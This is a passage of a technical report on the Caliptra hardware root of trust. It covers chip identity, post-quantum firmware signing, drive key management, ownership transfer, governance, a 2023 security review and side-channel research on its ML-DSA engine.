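How likely this is depends partly on where the secret comes from. If the vendor generates it in outside equipment and sends it to the fuses, that equipment could keep a copy or give several chips the same secret. In subsystem mode, Caliptra can generate the random value itself. Version 2.0 also protects the later step in which the chip asks the vendor's certificate authority to certify its IDevID key. In the first generation, a device between the chip and the authority could substitute its own request. Caliptra now authenticates the request with a secret key,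 so the authority can detect a substitute.

The owner's defence is field entropy. Caliptra has two slots of 16 bytes each, in fuses that the owner can burn once. The CHIPS Alliance expects the owner to use them when a new chip arrives:

1. In a secure room, the owner asks the chip to fill a slot. The chip should mix a value from the owner with random data of its own, so that neither side alone determines the result.
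2. At the next restart, *E* has changed, and so the chip has a new LDevID key.
3. The owner records the new LDevID in a register of its machines.
4. From then on, the owner accepts reports only if they lead back to that LDevID. An IDevID signature on any other LDevID no longer counts.

The thief can still compute *S*(IDevID), but the next step in the chain also needs *E*, which did not exist at the time of the theft. The thief therefore cannot use the stolen secret to impersonate the chip to its owner.

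The first weak point described in the specification is registration, because the only cryptographic evidence that the new LDevID is genuine is a signature from the IDevID key, which the thief may also hold. The owner therefore needs some other assurance, and must make sure that nobody can insert a forged LDevID over the network. A direct connection to a chip that is physically in the room would presumably be enough.

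There are also only two slots, so a company that buys used accelerators may find both full. The chip still works and still has an identity, but the new owner cannot refresh that identity. Field entropy doesn't help if somebody extracts the fuse data after the owner has filled the slots, for example when a chip goes back to the vendor for repair. Caliptra also has no general service for revoking an LDevID certificate, so owners have to keep a list of the certificates they accept or revoke a certificate authority further up the chain.

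Owners can leave the slots empty, but then the LDevID is only as secure as the IDevID, and a secret stolen at the factory would remain usable for the life of the chip.

An owner that does use field entropy also relies less on the vendor to vouch for the chip. The CHIPS Alliance lets owners choose which certificate in the chain to trust, and they can sign the LDevID key with their own certificate authority. Caliptra thus lets an owner share the power to issue identities, one of the four powers over a chip, at least for verifiers that accept the owner's certificates.

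### Signatures for a quantum future

Caliptra's conventional signatures use elliptic curves. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one, then sign firmware as the vendor or forge a chip's certificates. Vendors can't change a chip's read-only code after the chip leaves the factory, so they have to add defences against this attack years before they expect to need them.

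The first generation could already require a second signature on firmware, made with a method called LMS that relies only on hash functions. An LMS key can sign a limited number of times. The version in Caliptra arranges its one-time keys in a tree of height 15, which gives

2¹⁵ = 32,768 signatures

per tree, and a vendor may have 32 trees. That is ample for firmware releases but unsuitable for a chip that signs reports all day.

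Version 2.0 added Adams Bridge, an engine for ML-DSA, a newer standard signature that has no such limit. Caliptra now derives two sets of keys from the chain of secrets and issues two sets of certificates, one with elliptic curves and one with ML-DSA. It also checks two signatures on firmware, one using elliptic curves and the other using either LMS or ML-DSA. An attacker would have to break both, so an unexpected weakness in the newer method alone would not let in forged firmware.

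ML-DSA signatures are much larger than elliptic-curve ones, at 4,627 bytes against 96, and the Adams Bridge engine accounts for nearly a third of all the gates in the design. Version 2.1 extended the engine to ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on an encryption key. This protects against someone who records encrypted traffic today to decrypt it later with a quantum computer.

### Keys for storage

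The other main addition in version 2.1 is L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management), which manages the keys of drives that encrypt their own contents. In an AI data centre, such drives may hold model weights, training data and customers' files. Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025).

A self-encrypting drive needs its encryption key whenever it reads or writes, and ordinary drive firmware could leak that key. With L.O.C.K., Caliptra decrypts the key inside the vault, and hardware sends it straight to the drive's encryption circuit. The destination address locks at start-up, so firmware cannot redirect the key. L.O.C.K. also supports secure erasure with a signed confirmation, which helps a company prove it wiped a drive before selling it.

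An attacker who takes over Caliptra's runtime firmware can create new storage keys, but by design this does not expose data that the drive encrypted earlier under other keys. The CHIPS Alliance admits one gap, which arises when the firmware handles a copy of the storage key under a single layer of encryption. Malicious firmware that obtained this copy could load the key into the drive without the passwords or other secrets that the drive normally requires, so the firmware has to delete the copy immediately after use.

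Like Azure's Integrated HSM, L.O.C.K. cannot protect model weights once a server has loaded them into an accelerator.

### Work in 2026

The newest plans are for version 2.2, which lets a chip receive its start-up firmware over USB 2.0 and expands the testing of individual circuits. CHIPS Alliance (2026) published them in August in a programme for the Open Compute Project's October summit.

Engineers from Marvell and Altera propose extending Caliptra to be the only source of encryption keys for a chip's memory, network links and connections to other devices. The keys would travel between hardware blocks in encrypted form and never pass through firmware. Accelerators that work in large groups would then get the keys for the links between them from Caliptra. Microsoft's slides on Maia 100 left open where such keys come from.

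Two other projects address the limits of field entropy and the vendor's control over a chip's identity. In one, Karabulut and Mhatre of Microsoft describe hardware that can regenerate a chip's certificates from its internal secrets many times without a large bank of fuses. If Caliptra adopts this design, a second-hand buyer should be able to give a chip a new identity even when both field entropy slots are full.

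Andersen of Google and Damato of AMD present a standard way for operators and tenants to install their own identity certificates on a chip. The chip generates a new key pair and signs a request that ties the new key to its existing identity and current measurements. The operator's or tenant's certificate authority checks the request and issues the certificate. Early adopters can already do this with vendor-specific messages, and Andersen and Damato expect the method to become part of version 1.5 of SPDM, the protocol that server components use to authenticate one another. A tenant could then recognise a chip by a certificate it had issued, but would still rely on the chip's earlier identity when first enrolling the chip.

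## Who can approve the firmware on a Caliptra chip?

The vendor signs each release of Caliptra's own firmware, and the owner then adds a second signature. If the chip is set to accept only a specific owner's signature, neither party can change this firmware alone. This setting is optional, and without it the chip accepts a second signature from anybody. Different rules apply to the firmware of the accelerator around Caliptra, and they let the vendor waive its signature altogether.

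### Checking two signatures

A firmware release arrives with the public keys of both signers attached. At every full restart, Caliptra's read-only code makes these checks, which CHIPS Alliance sets out in more detail:

1. Caliptra hashes the vendor's list of public keys and compares the result with a hash that the vendor burned into the fuses at the factory.
2. It confirms that the vendor key in use is on that list and that no fuse has revoked it.
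3. It hashes the owner's public keys. If the chip holds an owner key hash, the two hashes must match. If that value is zero, Caliptra skips the comparison.
4. It checks the vendor's signature and the owner's signature on the release's header.
5. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, and the table contains a hash for each of Caliptra's two firmware layers. Caliptra recomputes all three hashes.
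6. It compares the security version number with the minimum in the fuses, unless another fuse has switched this check off.

If any check fails, the new firmware does not run. Each "signature" in the fourth step consists of a conventional signature and a quantum-resistant one.

The two signatures directly cover only the header, which keeps the number of slow signature checks low. The chain of hashes extends their protection to every byte of both firmware layers, but not to the firmware of the accelerator's compute cores.

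### When the chip does not know its owner

If the owner key hash is zero, Caliptra still checks the owner's signature, but with a public key that came in the same file. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign the vendor's release with it and attach the public key, so the check proves only that the signer holds the matching private key. In practice the vendor alone decides what Caliptra runs, because it can generate an "owner" key itself.

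Caliptra includes the owner key hash in the measurement *P* and in the certificate for the first firmware layer. The certificate also has a flag showing whether the chip had an owner hash in its fuses. A verifier that knows the real owner's key will detect when the key used is someone else's. If the owner's hash is missing from the chip, the owner can therefore still detect unapproved firmware, but the chip will not block it.

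Once Caliptra has accepted an owner key, it keeps that key until the next full restart. It rejects any live update that comes with a different key, so an intruder who takes over a running server cannot change the owner without first restarting the chip.

Caliptra also depends on other parts of the chip to identify its owner. A chip may have fuses for the owner key hash, but CHIPS Alliance does not require them. In subsystem mode, read-only code on the manufacturer control unit passes the non-secret fuse values to Caliptra. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, that code will be specific to each company that builds Caliptra into a chip. If the code passed on a zero or the hash of another key, Caliptra would apply the wrong rule without reporting an error. The owner could detect this from an attestation report, or by reviewing the vendor's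 code before buying.

### The list that governs the rest of the chip

In subsystem mode, Caliptra also checks the chip's other firmware against the signed manifest described earlier to determine whether it may run. CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* defines the manifest's format, which allows up to 127 pieces of firmware, each listed with its hash.

The vendor and the owner each have a firmware key and a separate key for signing manifests. Each party uses its firmware key to sign its manifest key. Palmer and colleagues describe the same kind of delegation, in which the party that controls a device authorises other keys to sign its firmware.

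The owner must always sign the list. The vendor's signature is optional, and a flag in the manifest determines whether Caliptra checks it. The vendor signs that flag, so nobody else can clear it. In its runtime firmware specification, CHIPS Alliance says a vendor that clears the flag gives up its power to enforce any particular firmware.

Combining this option with the owner key hash gives four possible answers to the question of who can approve an accelerator's firmware:

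| | Vendor must sign the list | Vendor has waived its signature |
|---|---|---|
| Chip holds an owner key hash | The vendor and that owner together | That owner alone |
| Chip holds no owner key hash | The vendor alone | Whoever delivers the firmware |

Only the first combination requires two parties to agree. The last is weak because someone who controls the server's management controller could take the vendor's genuine Caliptra release, add an owner signature made with a new key, and use that key to approve any list. The vendor's waiver would not prevent this, because it typically covers the flag, the version numbers and the vendor's own keys, but not the owner's key or the list. The unfamiliar owner key would still show up in attestation. An old waiver also stays usable until somebody raises the minimum manifest version in the chip's fuses.

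Each entry in a manifest has its own flags, one of which makes Caliptra skip verification of that piece of firmware. If that flag is set, Caliptra accepts any file that arrives under the entry's identifier. A party that signs a manifest therefore needs to check the flags as well as the hashes, or it could approve far more than it intended.

In passive mode, an owner key gives much less control. The owner can still veto changes to Caliptra's own firmware on a chip that holds the key's hash. Caliptra can also check a piece of firmware against a manifest sent by the chip, but the vendor's boot code acts on the result. CHIPS Alliance says that the manifest's authority should be independent of the keys for the chip's other secure boot system. A buyer of a passive-mode accelerator would therefore need to find out separately who can sign the firmware for its compute cores.

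### Replacing a key is different from requiring several

The vendor's fused hash covers a list of up to four elliptic-curve keys, plus either 32 LMS keys or four ML-DSA keys, so the vendor can replace a key that leaks. The vendor signs each release with one elliptic-curve key and one LMS or ML-DSA key. Burning a key's revocation fuse retires it, and the vendor signs the next release with another key from the list.

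Revocation is permanent. A chip with all four elliptic-curve keys revoked would accept no further firmware, so anyone who can burn the revocation fuses can also disable the chip. CHIPS Alliance requires chip makers to control who can burn fuses after a chip has left the factory, but lets them choose how.

The documentation is inconsistent about how many keys an owner can have. In the main Caliptra specification, the owner key hash covers a list of keys, so that an owner can rotate them. But CHIPS Alliance's specification for the read-only code allows only one elliptic-curve key and one quantum-resistant key. An owner limited to one pair would have to replace the hash to change keys.

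Even where a list is available, it does not create quorum signing. Suppose three organisations each put one key on the list, and let *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ stand for a valid signature from each. A rotation list accepts a release if

*s*₁ or *s*₂ or *s*₃

whereas a two-of-three quorum accepts it if

(*s*₁ and *s*₂) or (*s*₁ and *s*₃) or (*s*₂ and *s*₃)

With the list, any one of the three could approve firmware without telling the others. A thief would need to steal only one key, so adding organisations to the list makes the chip easier to take over. Requiring a quorum would take another mechanism, either in the chip or in how its key holders produce a signature.

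Each signer of Caliptra firmware uses two keys, one for each algorithm, but the format treats both as belonging to the same party, so they do not form a quorum. CHIPS Alliance also recommends creating the LMS keys in several hardware security modules at distant sites. This protects a vendor against losing a module, but does not require two sites to agree.

Neither the vendor nor the owner can change keys during a live update, so an operator that has to abandon a leaked key must restart every affected chip. This takes time across a large fleet.

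### Ownership that can change hands

An owner key hash in the fuses lasts as long as the chip. This suits a company that will use its accelerators until it scraps them, but a second-hand buyer could never install a key of its own. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, an article about reusing data-centre hardware, argues that burned-in keys send working machines to landfill and that old and new owners should not have to deal with each other directly.

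The solution is Device Ownership Transfer, which stores the owner's key outside the fuses but still ties it to one chip. Hillier and Zhang define the general scheme in their Open Compute Project specification. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, technical documentation with the same title as the article, describes the version for Caliptra's subsystem mode. It has four parts:

- The **code key** is the public key that the chip uses to check the owner's signature on firmware.
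- The **lock key** is a second public key. Whoever holds its private half can lock the chip to the owner or release it.
- The **sealed record** is a small file that contains both public keys. It sits in ordinary flash memory, where an attacker may be able to overwrite it, but the seal lets the chip detect any change.
- The **fuse counter** is a row of fuses, of which the chip burns one each time it is locked or released. An even count means that the chip is not locked to anyone, and an odd count means that it is.

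The seal is a keyed hash of the record. The chip derives the key for it from a secret of its own and the counter:

*K*(seal) = F( *K*(root), *m* )

Here *K*(root) is a secret unique to the chip, and F is a one-way function like the one in Caliptra's identity chain. If the counter stands at *n*, then

*m* = *n* when *n* is odd

*m* = *n* + 1 when *n* is even

When the count is odd, the chip recomputes the key that sealed its current record. When the count is even, the chip has no current record, so it prepares the key for the next record.

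Whenever a locked chip starts, the control unit reads the counter and fetches the record from flash. Caliptra derives the sealing key and checks the seal. If the seal is valid, the control unit gives Caliptra the hash of the code key, and Caliptra enforces it as it would a hash from the fuses.

### One chip and two owners

Suppose company A buys a new accelerator, uses it for a few years and sells it to company B.

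The counter starts at 0. A's management controller sends the chip A's code key and lock key. This requires no signature because the chip has no owner yet. After a reset, the chip enforces A's code key, but it loses the key when the power goes off.

To make the arrangement last, A sends a lock command signed with its private lock key. The chip writes a record containing A's two keys and seals it with F( *K*(root), 1 ). During the next reset, the chip checks the record again and burns a fuse, which moves the counter to 1. From then on, the chip runs only Caliptra firmware that both the vendor and A have signed.

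When A is ready to sell, it asks the chip for a challenge, signs it with the private lock key and returns the signed challenge. The chip burns a second fuse, which raises the counter to 2, and erases the record. A's code key remains until the chip is powered off, after which the chip has no owner. B then repeats A's first two steps with its own keys, and the counter rises to 3.

| Counter | State | Sealing key the chip derives | Record in flash |
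|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New, no owner | F( *K*(root), 1 ) | None |
| 1 | Locked to A | F( *K*(root), 1 ) | A's keys |
| 2 | Released | F( *K*(root), 3 ) | None |
| 3 | Locked to B | F( *K*(root), 3 ) | B's keys |

A former employee of A might keep a copy of A's record and write it over B's in the flash. Although this chip sealed the original, it will reject the copy, because the seal was made with a key that depends on the counter value 1 and the chip now checks records with a key that depends on 3. The attacker cannot turn the counter back because nobody can reset a fuse. Copying B's record to another accelerator also fails, since each chip has a different *K*(root).

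The attack still leaves the chip without a valid record, so it goes into recovery instead of starting normally. B can repair it by sending a backup of B's record, which the chip checks with the current sealing key before writing it to flash. The repair uses no fuse, and B remains the owner throughout. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to store backups in several places and to test them.

The number of unused fuses on a chip limits how many times it can change owners. CHIPS Alliance says in an example that 128 fuses allow 256 changes, but this contradicts its rule that each change uses one fuse. By that rule, 128 fuses allow 128 changes, or 64 cycles of locking and releasing, which is still far more than an accelerator is likely to need for resale.

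Key rotation could use up fuses faster. Hillier and Zhang define a command that lets an owner swap the code key without releasing the chip, as long as the lock key signs the change. The command summary for Caliptra lists no equivalent, so an owner would have to release the chip and lock it again, using two fuses each time.

### What the first owner has to watch for

A chip with an even count belongs to whoever claims it first. Hillier and Zhang chose this rule, known as trust on first use, because asking the vendor to authorise each buyer would be a heavy burden for companies that install chips in huge numbers. Hillier and Zhang accept the added risk that a thief could claim chips in transit, or that a compromised management controller or a malicious tenant could claim one before its rightful owner does.

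An intruder who locks a chip before its owner does can stop the owner from starting it. Caliptra's own firmware always needs the vendor's signature, but firmware for the rest of the chip may not. If it doesn't, the intruder can also run malicious firmware there. Owners can protect themselves by locking chips as soon as they arrive and checking attestation reports for the right keys. Hillier and Zhang recommend that vendors include the code key, the lock key and the ownership state in those reports.

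Owners who are content to rely on the vendor's signature can install a lock key without a code key. The chip then applies only the vendor's rules, but no one else can claim it. This would be a poor choice for a chip whose vendor has waived its signature on the manifest. Hillier and Zhang advise against using a lock key alone unless the vendor signs all the firmware and settings.

Owners also choose how secure the release step is. In the Open Compute Project's scheme, the challenge can be a fresh random number, an identifier unique to the chip, or a fixed value. A fixed value is convenient for a company retiring thousands of machines because one signature works on every chip with the same lock key, but anyone who obtains that signature can release all those chips.

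The code key and the lock key can belong to different parties. Hillier and Zhang suggest that a tenant could hold the code key while the owner of the hardware keeps the lock key. The tenant could then refuse firmware during its lease, and the owner could reclaim the chip afterwards. Hillier and Zhang add that the vendor must also sign the firmware that handles ownership commands, presumably because a tenant who controlled that firmware could make it ignore the owner. They say this use of the two keys is still under discussion.

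### The vendor's override key

Owners can lose their keys, and flash memory can fail. If the sealed record is damaged and no backup exists, the owner cannot release the chip in the normal way, because the chip needs the record to recognise the lock key. Caliptra therefore allows for a third key pair, which belongs to the vendor and lets the vendor remove an owner without the owner's consent. CHIPS Alliance calls it the "highest privilege key in the system".

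The vendor burns a hash of this key into the chip at the factory. The documentation gives the following procedure for using it:

1. The chip finds that its record is missing or damaged, and its read-only code waits for recovery commands.
2. The server's management controller requests an override and sends the vendor's public keys.
3. The chip compares a hash of those keys with the one in its fuses. If they match, it replies with a random 48-byte number.
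4. The holder of the vendor's private keys signs the number with both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key.
5. The chip checks both signatures and burns a fuse, which turns the odd count into an even one.
6. After a reset, the chip has no owner, and anyone can claim it.

In the reference version, the management controller holds the vendor's private keys. This would be dangerous on a real server, because an intruder who copied the keys could use them on every chip with the matching hash. A vendor would have good reason to keep the keys at a repair centre and sign challenges on request.

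The override lets honest owners recover a chip after a clerical error, and it lets a buyer recover accelerators that a thief has locked. Hillier and Zhang want repairs to go ahead without the current owner's authorisation, since the owner may have lost the means to give it.

However, the lock protects an owner who distrusts the vendor much less than it appears to. A cloud company might lock its accelerators so that the vendor cannot change their firmware alone. The vendor, perhaps under orders from a government, might then want to run a modified version on some of them. It cannot use its override key to forge the cloud company's signature, but it can use the key to remove the company as owner. It can then install a code key of its own and supply both signatures.

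The vendor would need access to the chips as well as the key, because someone has to deliver the commands through the management controller. The chip must also be in recovery under Caliptra's procedure, which is easy to arrange for anyone who can damage the record in flash. A vendor that has sold its chips would need an accomplice in the data centre, or would have to wait until a chip came back for repair. A company that designs accelerators for its own data centres already has both the key and the access. If such a company gave an outside body the owner's keys as a check on itself, it could use the override to remove that body's control.

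A careful verifier could detect a new code key, because it changes the owner key hash in the chip's certificates. A verifier that requires the old owner's key will reject the chip's report. The old owner can then withhold data, model weights or network access, but it cannot stop the chip from computing for someone else.

An owner can ask for a chip without the override. If the fuses for the override key's hash are all zero, the read-only code never accepts an override, and CHIPS Alliance describes the function as permanently disabled on that chip. Zeros are blank fuses, so a suspicious buyer would also want evidence that nobody can burn them later. Hillier and Zhang propose letting the owner switch off the override when installing its lock key, but they make this optional for vendors. Without the override, an accelerator may be beyond repair if its record and backups are lost.

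Without the override, a vendor could still interfere in other ways. CHIPS Alliance lets each chip maker decide how to create *K*(root) in Caliptra 2.0 and 2.1. A vendor that kept a copy of this secret could compute the sealing key and forge a record naming any owner, without changing the fuse counter. Chip makers also decide whether read-only code or updatable firmware burns the counter's fuses. If updatable firmware burns them, the lock depends partly on who can sign updates.

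The hashes for the owner's key, the override key and the debug keys all use the same format, so a chip maker could use one key pair for all three roles. The documentation warns that this is not a security recommendation and that different parties would usually hold these keys. If the vendor discloses the fuse values, a buyer can compare them to check whether the roles share a key.

### OpenTitan's stricter hand-over

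OpenTitan, the open-source design related to Google's Titan, handles ownership transfers differently. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, only the current owner can release a locked chip, and the chip's maker has no override. An owner who wants to return a chip to its maker for resale has to unlock it first.

A new owner can claim a released OpenTitan chip only after the previous owner or the chip's maker signs the new owner's public keys. When the chip accepts those keys, it generates a new random secret, which gives it a new identity in attestation. It keeps the previous owner's keys until the new owner's software has started successfully, in case the new keys are faulty. Once the handover is complete, the chip begins to attest as the new owner's.

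These rules better protect an owner against its supplier and against a thief who intercepts a released chip. But they require more coordination between buyers and sellers, which Device Ownership Transfer was meant to avoid. An owner that loses its unlocking key also has no documented way to get the maker's help.

OpenTitan's protection against the maker is also limited. The maker signs the ROM extension, the software in flash memory that checks unlock requests. A maker could presumably sign a version that ignores the lock, if it were able to install it. An owner would therefore still want attestation reports that identify the ROM extension's version, and a way to inspect that version.

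## How open is Caliptra, who governs it, and which chips contain it?

Anyone can read Caliptra's design and build it into a chip, but four companies decide what goes into the official version. Few chip makers have said which of their products contain it.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra at an Open Compute Project summit in October 2022, as Shah (2022) reported in *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*. Nvidia had joined after the other three, according to SemiAnalysis. The companies released version 0.5 of the specification and early circuit code. The Open Compute Project said at the time that roots of trust differed too much from one chip to the next. In the same announcement, Partha Ranganathan of Google said open development would let the community "collectively harden" one block for many kinds of chip.

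The Open Compute Project still publishes the major revisions of the specification. The CHIPS Alliance, the Linux Foundation's group for open chip design, maintains the code and the working documents.

### What the licence allows

Caliptra's code is released under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the design without paying. The licence does not require companies to publish their changes, so a chip maker could lawfully alter Caliptra's circuits, keep the changes secret and sell the result.

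It could not freely call the result Caliptra, because the project controls the name. Manufacturers must pass a trademark audit before they can claim to use Caliptra, according to *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a webinar advertisement from the test-equipment company Keysight. Many combine this audit with a review under OCP SAFE, the programme in which approved security firms examine firmware. The trademark is thus the project's main way to keep different vendors' versions alike.

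CHIPS Alliance lists ten public code repositories. They contain the circuit designs, the read-only code, both layers of Caliptra's firmware, the control unit's software, and tools for building and testing them. Adams Bridge, the engine for quantum-resistant cryptography, alone has 47,600 lines of circuit code, according to Saarinen (2025) in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*. Developers can run the design in a simulator or load it onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. Outside researchers have used both methods to find weaknesses in Adams Bridge without a finished Caliptra chip.

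### Three votes out of four

Anyone who signs a contributor agreement can submit code, and anyone can attend the weekly meetings. A committee of the four founding companies decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to a CHIPS Alliance slide deck. The committee also decides how the project governs itself and who may use the trademark.

If each company has one vote, a change needs three votes, so any two companies can block it but one alone cannot. Google and Microsoft run large clouds, while AMD and Nvidia mainly sell processors, so a change needs support from at least one company of each kind. If a fifth company joined, a change would need four votes, and any two members could still block it.

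These votes give the four companies shared control of only the published design. Each vendor signs the Caliptra firmware for its own chips, so the committee cannot change what a chip in a data centre runs. It also cannot stop a vendor from signing a modified version, although it could refuse that vendor the trademark.

The slide deck is undated, but its roadmap ends at version 2.1 in September 2025. The binding rules are in the project's technical charter. The founding group seems to have stayed the same, since CHIPS Alliance named the same four companies as Caliptra's partners when it released version 2.1 in October 2025.

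The wider CHIPS Alliance has more members, whose rights depend on their tier. In August 2026, it listed AMD, Google and Microsoft as Platinum members, Marvell as Gold, and Intel and Nvidia as Silver. Each Platinum member appoints a voting representative to the alliance's own technical council, which oversees all its projects. Nvidia's Silver membership brings no such seat, so its influence over Caliptra comes from its place on the founders' committee. *CHIPS Alliance 2025* (Mains, 2026) lists Cisco, Microchip, Rambus and Synopsys among the new members in 2025. Mains, then the alliance's executive director, also mentions a supplemental fund for joint investment in Caliptra.

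Intel engineer Dirk Blevins was on the programme for an October 2026 panel on using Caliptra and other tools to attest AI work across machines run by different organisations. This is weak evidence that Intel's products contain Caliptra, since a company can join the alliance without building Caliptra into anything.

Amazon's position is less clear. It was not a founder, and it is not among the members the alliance named in August 2026 or those Mains says joined in 2025. Both lists are incomplete, and Amazon could use the design without being a member.

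### What each vendor adds in private

The published design covers only the Caliptra block, or the larger subsystem around it. It does not show buyers how a vendor connected that block or subsystem to the rest of the chip.

In *Caliptra Security Assessment*, Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) of NCC Group urged the project to let Caliptra fetch its own firmware from flash memory, so that a verifier would have to trust less private boot code.

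Two chips with identical Caliptra code could differ greatly in how well they resist a physical attack, because resistance depends on choices that the code does not determine, such as where each gate sits on the silicon and whether sensors detect abnormal voltage. Kisliakov and colleagues recommended adding such sensors or other hardware defences to a later version.

Vendors also run the factory step that gives a chip its secrets. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the sequence from blank fuses to a production chip but lets the chip maker choose when in manufacturing to carry it out. One vendor might do this in its own guarded room and another on a contractor's test floor. The guide also allows vendors to extend the standard fuse layout.

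Finally, each vendor has to get its products certified. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra as ready for FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, so a product containing it should be able to pass. But each validation applies to a particular module, so validating the published code once for every future chip is not possible. Certification is more complicated for storage drives. Choi and Park of Samsung prepared a talk for October 2026 on how laboratory assessment under the standard differs between Caliptra and L.O.C.K., its key manager for drives.

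A certificate may also prove less than buyers expect. Saarinen noted in May 2025 that FIPS validation of quantum-resistant modules consisted of checking for correct outputs and going through a checklist. The higher levels of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, include attempts to break into the product, and Saarinen says those levels are a common requirement for roots of trust.

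### From source code to silicon

Firmware is the easier part to check. Anyone can compile the published source, hash the result and compare that hash with the one in a chip's attestation report. The comparison works only if the compiler produces the same file each time and the vendor hasn't modified the source.

No such test exists for circuits. A vendor's software turns Caliptra's code into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout, which a factory prints onto silicon. Somebody could alter the design at any of these stages. For example, an altered key vault might behave normally except that it releases its keys when it receives a secret command. Attestation would not expose the change, because the report lists firmware and settings, and the altered hardware would produce the report.

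An auditor inside the vendor could close much of this gap by comparing the vendor's copy of Caliptra with the public version, and then using equivalence-checking software to prove that the final gates compute the same functions as the source. A shared design reduces the work, since an auditor who has learned it for one vendor can apply most of that knowledge to the next. Keysight does not say in its advertisement whether the trademark audit includes both steps.

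Checking the factory's work requires actual chips. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph the circuits and compare them with the intended layout. The vendor would have to share that layout, and the process destroys the chip, so the laboratory can examine only a sample. If a fraction *p* of the chips have been altered and the laboratory examines *n* chosen at random, its chance of finding at least one altered chip is

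1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

assuming it recognises every alteration it sees. If one chip in 100 is altered, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the same confidence requires about 30,000 chips. Sampling could therefore deter a vendor from changing every accelerator, but a backdoor in a few chips meant for one customer would probably escape.

Phadke of Microsoft and Costa of KonaSense propose recording each package of a server's management firmware in a public log that nobody can rewrite. A verifier could then check the packages a machine measured at start-up against the log. This would help outsiders detect secret firmware, but not secret circuits.

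### The 2023 firmware review

Microsoft hired NCC Group to examine Caliptra before version 1.0. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) gives the version as 0.9, and Google's Þórður Björnsson was a joint recipient. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the read-only code and the two firmware layers in August and September 2023. The circuits were outside the formal scope, but the reviewers consulted them and briefly checked the elliptic-curve engine.

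They reported 26 findings:

| Severity | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | None |
| High | 2 | Another part of the chip could get Caliptra to run unsigned firmware |
| Medium | 5 | Response times could reveal the handles that give access to attestation keys |
| Low | 6 | Caliptra did not always clear memory as intended |
| Informational | 13 | The build tools used outdated software libraries |

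The unsigned-firmware flaw defeated Caliptra's most basic function. Caliptra shared its hash engine with the rest of the chip, and each side was supposed to lock the engine before using it. But Caliptra's check that it held the lock left a brief gap, and Caliptra could read the engine's result even while the other side held the lock. Malicious code elsewhere in the chip could exploit this to make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image and then run a different one. The reviewers advised blocking all outside access to the engine.

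The other high-severity flaw was in attestation. Caliptra keeps a tree of records from which it derives keys for different parts of the chip. Adding one branch could change a setting in the parent record, which would change the key that another branch used. A report might then carry a certificate for one key and a signature from another, so an uncompromised chip would fail verification.

Kisliakov and colleagues were more doubtful about Caliptra's resistance to glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the chip at a precise moment to make it skip an instruction or misread a value. Caliptra kept a count of steps as it ran important functions, added random delays, and stopped if the count was wrong. These defences protected only functions that programmers had marked, all of them in the read-only code, and not values read from fuses or registers. The reviewers compared finding all the gaps to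 "playing whack-a-mole".

The reviewers were happier with the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. They found only one memory-corruption problem, and it had little impact. However, the firmware contained hundreds of blocks where programmers had switched off some of Rust's checks, and the reviewers did not have time to examine them all.

NCC Group retested the code in October 2023 and confirmed the fixes. It lists 25 findings as fixed and one informational finding as an accepted risk.

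This review came before subsystem mode and Adams Bridge, which current versions include, so it offers no direct evidence about either. In its later slide deck, CHIPS Alliance states that Caliptra's circuits, read-only code and firmware have all had OCP SAFE audits, and that the control unit's software will have one too, but it gives no findings. For version 2.2, Google, Microsoft and the non-profit chip developer lowRISC have expanded tests that feed individual circuits large numbers of random but valid inputs and track which functions have been tested.

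The project publishes security advisories separately for each code repository and can assign official vulnerability identifiers itself. It raises a firmware release's security version number when a serious flaw requires it. That number is still zero for every release in the CHIPS Alliance's list of compatible releases from 1.0 to 2.0, which suggests that the project had not yet found a firmware flaw serious enough to shut out older releases.

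### Attacks on Adams Bridge

Several outside researchers have looked for side channels in Adams Bridge. A side channel is a physical effect, such as a change in power consumption, that varies with secret data. Side channels are a serious concern here because Adams Bridge signs with a chip's private keys.

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025), in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, demonstrated such an attack on an FPGA. (Merve Karabulut of Florida Atlantic University is not the Karabulut who works on Caliptra at Microsoft.) They recorded the power consumption of 10,000 signing operations on different messages. During each one, the hardware multiplies a secret number *s* by a number *c* that an attacker can calculate, and stores the product:

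*a* = *s* × *c*

The power consumption depends partly on how many bits change when the register takes the value *a*. For each of the roughly 8.4 million possible values of *s*, the researchers predicted how many bits changed in every recorded operation and calculated how closely the predictions followed the measured power. The correct value gave the best match, and Karabulut and Azarderakhsh report a 99.99% success rate.

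A security feature made the attack easier. Caliptra has Adams Bridge set its registers to zero after each operation so that no secrets remain. The attacker therefore knows the starting value, and the number of changed bits is the number of 1s in *a*.

The version that Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked, from October 2024, had no defences against side channels and was not documented as having any. The attacker also needs physical access and thousands of different messages. In their scenario, the attacker gets the messages by loading different firmware so that Caliptra signs different certificates. That would be difficult on a production chip, because Caliptra accepts only signed firmware. It would be easier on a chip that holds no owner key hash, where anyone can supply a new owner key and so change the certificate. Even then, a verifier that checks both of Caliptra's certificate chains would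 also require an elliptic-curve signature.

By May 2025, Adams Bridge 1.0 had some masking, a defence that splits a secret *x* into two random-looking shares:

*x* = *x*₀ + *x*₁ (mod *q*)

Here *q* is a fixed prime number. Neither share alone reveals anything about *x*, so an attacker has to combine measurements of both. Saarinen found that the masking covered only two steps of signing and left the stored secret key and key generation unprotected.

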